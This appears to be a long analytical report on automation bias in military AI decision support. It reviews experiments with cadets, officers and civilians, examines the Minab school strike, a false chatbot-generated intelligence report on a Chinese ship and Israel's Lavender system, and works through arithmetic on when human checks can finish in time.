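Few participants in the laboratory experiments served in the armed forces. Since 2022, several research teams have tested larger groups, including cadets, officers and Israeli military personnel, on military decisions. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice from an AI system, while civilians in a drone simulation usually deferred to a robot that gave random advice. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured and from whether participants could check the advice.

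### Identifying an aircraft twice

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

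In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Whatever the description, the advice was right or wrong at random, and participants got no feedback that might have revealed this.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. The well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate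 their own understanding. However, the estimate for the group with the most knowledge and experience is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who took good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. To show bias, researchers have to separate the rounds with wrong advice from the rest.

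### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

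| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easy AI rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Predicted chance of doing so when the AI was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported "algorithm aversion", as a share of easy AI rounds | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The two error rates differ mainly in their denominators. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The reported denominator of 516 is close to that total, so it includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Counting only the half in which the AI was wrong roughly doubles the rates, to 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, close to the adjusted figures. For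 cadets, the higher figure is the better measure of how often they will accept a mistaken identification.

Even that figure excludes rounds in which a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI made the same mistake. The cadet had no reason to switch, so the researchers did not count these rounds as automation bias. In combat, an operator who receives false confirmation of a mistake may be just as likely to fire on a friendly aircraft as one who switches to the AI's wrong answer.

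### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but their numbers probably do not show this. They write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but random advice would contradict about half of the answers, leaving around 260 cadet rounds instead of 516. They also define following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

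The cadets' practice scores support this reading. The AI would have been right in about 258 of their easy rounds, and the researchers coded 229 of these, or 89 percent, as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 percent of those rounds. In the practice rounds, they were right 77 percent of the time.

A rough correction changes this result. If the cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, about 60 of their first answers were wrong when the AI was right. They switched to the correct answer in about 29 of those rounds, so they rejected good advice about half the time. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because the time limit and hidden features would have lowered the cadets' scores. But the cadets may have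 been better than the public at both refusing bad advice and accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted less aversion among cadets and thought their data contradicted that prediction.

Horowitz and Kahn used a stricter definition in the appendix to their earlier paper, counting advice as well used when the person's first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched. Applying the same test to the cadets' data, and counting those who did not switch, would settle the question. Kahn and colleagues again cite USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, a doubtful example because Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

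### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training for the cadets being less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also favour this explanation but say they cannot prove it. All West Point cadets learn some fundamentals of AI, and 33 of the 236 answered both knowledge questions correctly, a far higher share than in the public survey. But once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, knowledge and experience of AI, as the survey measured them, did not predict who followed wrong advice.

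The cadets may have been better at recognising the aircraft, which would have given them better reason to disagree with the AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools spread widely in between. The cadets were American and 72 percent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit. Testing the same cadets before and after a course on AI would measure the effect of training better.

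The cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the ordinary adults in the first survey. Whatever the cause, this gap weakens Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that ordinary adults could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. They had argued that there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform differently.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser the researchers described as well-tested as for one described as still in testing, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues put the cadets' overall switching rate at 6.5 percent in their text and 14 percent in a table, so the ratio is more dependable than the levels. They interpret the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than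 the other. Personnel who trust testing still need honest test results, which Patriot crews did not get before 2003.

The advice was also easier to resist than a real air-defence console's, because everyone gave an answer before seeing it, and people who do this are less likely to adopt a machine's mistake. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The cadets faced no superior officer or enemy fire, and they lost nothing by taking a few more seconds over the final answer.

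### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to the conditions of a targeting staff. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

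In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die, but more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

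The experiment is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence about whether they rely too much on either. People who approved nearly every strike that human officers recommended, and slightly fewer of those the AI recommended, would seem averse to algorithms in this comparison even if they should have rejected many of both. To establish bias or aversion in the strict sense, researchers would need to know which recommendations were sound.

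The same doubt applies to the effect of extra detail. Explanations that raise approval correct an unreasonable suspicion if the AI's recommendations are good, but if the recommendations are bad, the same explanations make people less cautious when they should be most careful. This happened to the radiologists who overdiagnosed because they followed highlighted maps.

### What officers say they trust

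Attitude surveys cover more senior people than the behavioural experiments do. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now a professor at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge a series of invented cases with randomly varied features, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately.

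Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

Civilian deaths affected trust most, with the highest number reducing it by 0.31 (about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale) compared with the lowest. The highest level of precision offered raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. It made little difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space,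 or whether China or Russia also had it. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The officers' ratings suggest that they would not defer to a machine without question. However, the descriptions they read included the number of civilians killed, which an officer deciding whether to act on a recommendation does not yet know. The ratings therefore show what officers think of a system once they know its results, and are a poor guide to whether they would notice a mistake beforehand. Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technologies used by forces in the field. He argues that their attitudes probably carry over between the two, which the survey did not test.

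Junior personnel are also more guarded than some researchers expected. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examined the common assumption that future officers will readily trust AI in war. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research shows that cadets trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets gave similarly mixed answers. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

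Such answers do not reliably predict what people do. In the West Point experiment, neither cadets' nor civilians' general beliefs about AI predicted whether they would follow its wrong advice, once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warns that officers may approve systems they distrust, and calls this a serious problem. They may do so because superiors want the system or because an adversary has one, and then have to rely on it despite private doubts.

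### Deferring to a robot about whom to kill

Among these experiments, deference was strongest in a drone simulation with civilian participants. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

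The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, left the final decision to them, and agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Reversal rates were similar for the related decision about whether to fire. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were 72 percent accurate, but their final answers were only 54 percent accurate when the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

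The task had only two possible answers, so whenever the robot disagreed with a participant, one of them had to be wrong. Participants were usually right, which means most of the robot's objections were mistaken. Participants couldn't know this because they never learned whether earlier answers had been correct. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their answers was understandable given that belief, but they were mistaken to hold it on so little evidence.

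The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-sized humanoid was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen. Online, people reversed 65 percent of the identifications disputed by a plain machine that responded in a text box, compared with 68 percent for a talking humanoid. Military software without a face or voice could therefore have much the same influence.

These rates look far higher than those in the aircraft surveys partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the adviser disagreed. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, random advice would have contradicted about half of people's answers. If almost nobody switched when the adviser agreed with them, the overall switching rate of 23 percent implies that people gave way in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. Most of the remaining difference may be because participants in the aircraft surveys had more chance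 to check their answers. In the easier rounds, they could compare the wings and tail with a guide, whereas in the drone simulation the symbol had disappeared and participants had only a brief memory of it. People who held firm against the robot had started out more confident (about 66 percent on average) than those who gave way (49 percent).

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiments cannot show whether people defer to robots in particular or to anyone who sounds competent. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 U.S. military cadets. The cadets spent three months in a command-and-control simulation, where either a robot or a human assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. They then faced a hypothetical choice among five options, ranging from saving all the civilians to saving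 all the soldiers.

The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answers, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human. The assistant then advised protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answers. The experiment had so few cadets that it could have missed a modest difference between the robot's influence and the human's. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

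A commander should find the second reversal as worrying as the first. The assistant gave the cadets no new facts, only a different recommendation, and most of those who had followed the first recommendation changed their answers again after the second. After three months of working with the assistant, they still had no settled view of when to disregard it. But this was a moral dilemma without a correct answer, and a cadet who changes an answer after hearing a good argument is not necessarily deferring.

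### Responsibility and refusing an order

An operator who feels less responsible for a decision may also feel less need to question it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Caspar and colleagues (2025) tested this with cadets playing drone operators. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, the cadets had to decide whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk to others nearby. They worked with two AI systems that behaved differently.

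The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event oneself, rose in the morally difficult cases. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to judge the delay between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when they feel in control. The two results are compatible because a person can feel fully in control of pressing a button and still think someone else shares the blame. The lower reported responsibility is more troubling for an organisation that relies on operators to object, although the experiment does not show that it made cadets less careful.

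In all of these experiments, participants could reject the machine's advice without disobeying anyone. Real machine-generated orders often carry a superior's authority, as when a staff officer sends out a tasking that a machine drafted. Tossell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people obeyed robots in a position of authority about as much as they obeyed human authorities. But taking orders from a robot is different from receiving a computer's output through a human chain of command, where refusal can end a career.

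Research on orders given by humans suggests why this difference matters. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians and military officer cadets who could disobey an authority figure, using brain scans and an indirect measure of agency. When the cadets disobeyed, even to help someone, they had a weaker sense of agency than the civilians. The researchers suggest that disobedience may be a more complex decision for cadets, and one they do not take full authorship of. If both this result and the drop in reported responsibility hold outside the laboratory, a junior officer who receives a tasking drafted by software may feel less responsible for carrying it out and less able to see a refusal as their own decision.

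## AI decision support in war: what the record shows

The AI systems that militaries now use in war mostly work at an earlier stage than Patriot and Aegis, before anyone is ready to fire. They are decision-support software, which gathers data and suggests identifications, targets or courses of action but formally leaves the decision to a person. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to nominate targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, who give these examples, add that most such systems are still in development.

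The United States relies most heavily on the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It produces recommendations and draft plans, so in principle a person can refuse each one. No military has published an investigation of an AI-assisted strike comparable to the Vincennes report, so it is much harder to tell whether anyone could refuse them in practice than it was for the shootdowns.

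### How Maven moves a target from data to approval

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that used computer vision to identify objects in images. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, the writer of a book on the project describes an early ambition to build "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that an officer could click to get coordinates for a strike. Google did not renew its part in the project, and the officer behind the idea took it to Palantir. Every U.S. combatant command, the top level of headquarters for operations, now has the system. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

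The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a description of Maven's functions that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference that month. The right-hand column below shows where people can formally intervene, but not how carefully they do so.

| Stage | What Maven does | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Building the picture | Combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data | Keep the underlying intelligence databases up to date |
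| Nominating a target | Points out possible targets | Review the intelligence and reject the nomination |
| Choosing a unit | Identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike | Choose another unit |
| Drafting the attack | Generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions | Edit the draft or ask for another |
| Approving the strike | Sends the information to senior commanders | Approve or refuse |

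Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. They also acknowledge that it cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg reporting. A commander who gives final approval for a strike therefore still depends on records that someone else wrote before the targeting process began. Patriot crews are in a similar position when they fire the missiles themselves but let the computer identify the track.

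Maven's main attraction is speed. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also report that the time needed fell by a factor of 100, but that figure may describe the labour saved, since the two staffs differ in size by the same factor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that U.S. officials in the Iran war spoke of cutting work from hours or days to seconds.

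There is less public information about accuracy. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven was about 60 percent accurate and human analysts were 84 percent accurate. Those figures are old for this technology, and they measure the software alone. A commander needs to know how often the software and its reviewers together approve a wrong target. Much of what the public knows about the working system comes from Palantir. A Pirate Wires profile, for example, is based on the company's demonstrations and interviews with its staff.

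### Trials of machine-generated plans

When Maven drafts an attack, it takes over work that staff officers used to do. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, divides a staff officer's work into five stages: a requirement arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper, course of action or briefing, and someone follows it through. Canter has done this work at the Pentagon and the White House and wants to automate much of it. But he warns that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. He also warns that people under high stress may surrender to automation bias.

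The U.S. Air Force has tested software on the fourth of these stages in a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers and AI tools worked on the same kinds of tactical problem. In 2025 the Air Force reported that software could generate courses of action in about ten seconds, while human teams took about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude said of the early results that not all of the software's plans were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later round, 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people produced in about 19 minutes.

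These results suggest that AI tools can already plan better than a hurried human team, at least on the problems the Air Force chose. But the 97 percent figure is for the best software, so comparing it with people in general somewhat favors AI. The scores also don't show whether operators could spot the bad plans. At 97 percent, about one plan in 33 would still fail, and an officer who has not worked through the problem may struggle to tell which one.

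A plan can also look valid but be based on false information. If a database lists a school as a military building, software can choose the right aircraft, route and bomb for attacking it.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children. As of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but had said the attack "correlated" with U.S. strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

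The school was hit during an exceptionally fast campaign. U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first figure is the number of targets struck, which doesn't show that AI chose them. The Decoder makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's language model Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The software can't have discovered all of them, because the Minab compound had been in a U.S. database for well over ten years.

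The best-supported explanation for the strike is that that database entry was out of date and still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says that satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack.

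Outsiders suggested the same explanation within days. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) carried a review of commercial satellite images by the broadcaster NPR, which found signs of a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex and said outdated targeting information might explain the hit on the school. This part of the account therefore does not depend entirely on anonymous officials.

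According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note in a tool that had no link to the target database. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes, but that the findings never reached the database. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. By these accounts, the people approving the strike may never have seen the warnings. Some headlines nonetheless say that the military ignored them, which suggests that someone in the targeting process read them and carried on.

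### How much Maven contributed

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike changed over the year. In March, according to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to U.S. Central Command. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign also blamed people, pointing to out-of-date target lists that humans had compiled.

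Bloomberg's reporting in September attributed a larger role in the strike to Maven. Pentagon investigators had concluded that excessive use of Maven contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images, according to the French technology site Developpez in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. The headline says Palantir's AI was behind the strike, which is a stronger claim than the investigators' finding. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

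The officials who blamed human records and the investigators who blamed reliance on Maven could both be right. People could have written the false entry, and Maven could then have passed it on as a recommendation while working as Palantir designed it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes this view, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. In that case, Palantir's defence would be the same as the Navy's defence of Aegis in 1988, that the system did what its makers had promised.

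Several people could have questioned the target. The analyst who noticed the changes had the right evidence, but apparently no way to attach it to the target's record. The database staff could have compared the entry with newer images, but they had many entries to update and a war was about to start. A reviewer who opened a recent image of the site could have seen the playground. Public accounts don't show whether anyone did this, what Maven displayed about the age of its information, or how long the review took. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for such reviews is "exceedingly small". He was describing these systems in general and gave no figure for Minab.

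The commander had the clearest authority to refuse but probably knew the least about this building. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it does not show that the human had any reason to hesitate.

The evidence for automation bias at Minab is therefore indirect. The investigators reportedly found excessive reliance, and their finding deserves weight because they interviewed service members involved in the strike. But outsiders cannot judge whether the reliance was excessive without knowing what contrary evidence the reviewers could see, or how often Maven's nominations had been wrong before. If the reviewers saw only the false entry, they trusted a military database, as targeting staff did long before AI. If Maven led them to skip an image check they would otherwise have made, that would be the weak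 form of automation bias.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. Even if nobody at Minab trusted the software too much, a faster process leaves less time to find the missing note.

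### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence to the process and strengthened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

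These changes address the right problem, since a flag on an old entry gives the reviewer a specific reason to check it. But the flag is an automated alert, and none of the remedies in Skitka's experiments reduced the errors people made when an alert was missing. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a reviewer who finds a mistake has to get it fixed elsewhere, or the entry may reappear in another target list. No published test shows how many stale entries the new checks catch.

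The Pentagon has released little information for judging the changes. In March it began investigating the Iran school strike, and it interviewed service members involved, but had not published its findings by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

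### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the U.S. military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. U.S. forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

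Military aircraft were already in the air by then. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were also preparing to board the ship (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

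This entire account rests on anonymous sources, and no official appears to have confirmed or denied it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. CNN's sources did not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, but it used classified databases, so it was probably not an ordinary public chatbot.

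The analyst was in the best position to question the chatbot's answer, having seen both the answer and the manifest information behind it. It is unclear how easy the mistake was to notice. If the manifest listed farm machinery, a quick comparison would have exposed the error, but if it listed specialised industrial parts, the analyst might have needed an expert. Reformatting the answer then removed most of the signs that would have helped anyone else question it. The report looked like those that officers normally treat as reliable, and they apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

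Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, while acknowledging that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI. That diagnosis is plausible for the analyst, though still an inference. It fits the officers who prepared the raid poorly, since people cannot rely too much on an automated aid they do not know was used. The officers trusted a colleague's report but had no record of where its conclusion came from.

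Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, made a related point to Keating. Bad intelligence officers have always failed to question or explain where their data came from, she said, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but CNN found that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

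This is the most encouraging of the three cases because someone stopped the operation. The accounts do not identify who asked for the closer look or what prompted it, so we cannot tell whether a routine procedure worked or one person became suspicious. The officers probably had more time than a Patriot crew, since a cargo ship moves slowly and they could have boarded it later. Even so, the check came after the aircraft had taken off, and requesting the original manifest before the report went out would have taken much less effort.

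### Lavender and the "rubber stamp"

The Israeli military used Lavender, an AI system, to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza. The main public account is an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, based on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

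The officers also said that the military checked a sample of Lavender's output before approving wider use and knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no real connection to an armed group. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. No public data supports the officers' figures.

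The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and military orders.

Later reporting challenged the claim about review times. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. But they discuss the controversy only in a single footnote, so their challenge weakens the original account without refuting it.

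The two accounts differ on who made the main decision. In the +972 account, the reviewer was the last safeguard but did little checking. Confirming that the target was a man could reveal that a phone now belonged to a woman, but not that Lavender had wrongly marked a civilian man as a militant. In the account that Kahn and colleagues favour, commanders had already decided how much uncertainty to tolerate, and a reviewer who rejected every doubtful name would have departed from their policy. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewer also had evidence from outside Lavender and permission to apply a stricter standard.

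If reviewers believed Lavender was more accurate than it was, or skipped evidence they should have consulted, they relied on it too much, and automation bias is the right term. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and approved its use anyway, they made a deliberate choice about acceptable harm, which people can condemn on moral or legal grounds without attributing it to misplaced trust in a computer. The anonymous testimony is consistent with both explanations, and both may have applied to different people.

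In an experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli military personnel were warier of an AI system's recommendations than of human officers'. The experiment does not settle the matter either, because its participants had no superior demanding more targets.

### No error rates and no comparison

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from these cases. After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators could establish when a sailor pressed a particular button, but at Minab the public does not know which images the reviewers opened or whether anyone objected. Amnesty International USA complained that no further information had emerged about the possible use of AI in the decision. It also noted that Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

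The cases also became public because something went wrong and people then talked to reporters. As with the shootdowns, refusals leave little public trace, so they probably look rarer than they are. But wrong strikes where journalists and investigators can't go may also go unreported, which would make the software and its reviewers look better than they are. There is no good way to tell which distortion is larger.

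Nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for Maven in the war. That would require knowing how many targets it nominated, how many were wrong and how many of those reviewers caught. According to Hudson, who cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 U.S. strikes in Iran. Dividing the known mistakes by that total would be misleading, because it would leave out undiscovered mistakes and the nominations that people rejected.

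Researchers could measure Maven's effect most directly by comparing strikes planned with it to similar strikes planned without it, but its use was so nearly universal that few such strikes exist. Comparisons with earlier wars are weak because the targets, weapons and pace were different. An earlier human-only process might have used the same outdated entry and hit the same school, but it might also have struck fewer places on the first day and left analysts more time to update their records.

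Lewis argued to O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision. The U.S. military has not published how often reviewers rejected Maven's nominations, or how often assessments after a strike showed that an approved target was wrong. It could begin by counting both from its own files.

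## When a human check can change the outcome: time, base rates and independent evidence

Without published rejection rates, nobody outside the military can measure how often human checks prevent a wrong strike, but arithmetic can show when a check could prevent one. The check has to finish in time, and its result has to be strong enough evidence to change the decision. The numbers below are invented for illustration unless the text cites a source.

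### The time budget

Suppose a radar first tracks a threat at 60 kilometres, closing at one kilometre per second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. If the computer takes 10 seconds to classify the track and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 30 seconds to decide. A check that takes 40 seconds cannot finish. In general, a check is possible only if

check time ≤ R/v − classification time − intercept time,

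where R is the range at first detection and v is the closing speed.

The crew needs a radar with 10 kilometres more range, a check that takes 10 seconds less, or a way to do part of the work before the track appears. More diligent operators would not solve this problem. If three such tracks appear together, one operator has only 10 seconds for each. A slower object, closing at a quarter of a kilometre per second, would leave 210 seconds for the check.

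If time runs out before anyone verifies the system's label for a target, a system under management by consent does not fire, so a real missile gets through. Under management by exception, the system fires on the unverified label.

The crew might gain time by launching first and checking while the interceptor flies. In this example, they could launch as late as 40 seconds after detection and finish the check at 50 seconds, leaving 10 seconds to call the missile off. That works only if the missile can still respond to a hold-fire order and someone is ready to give it.

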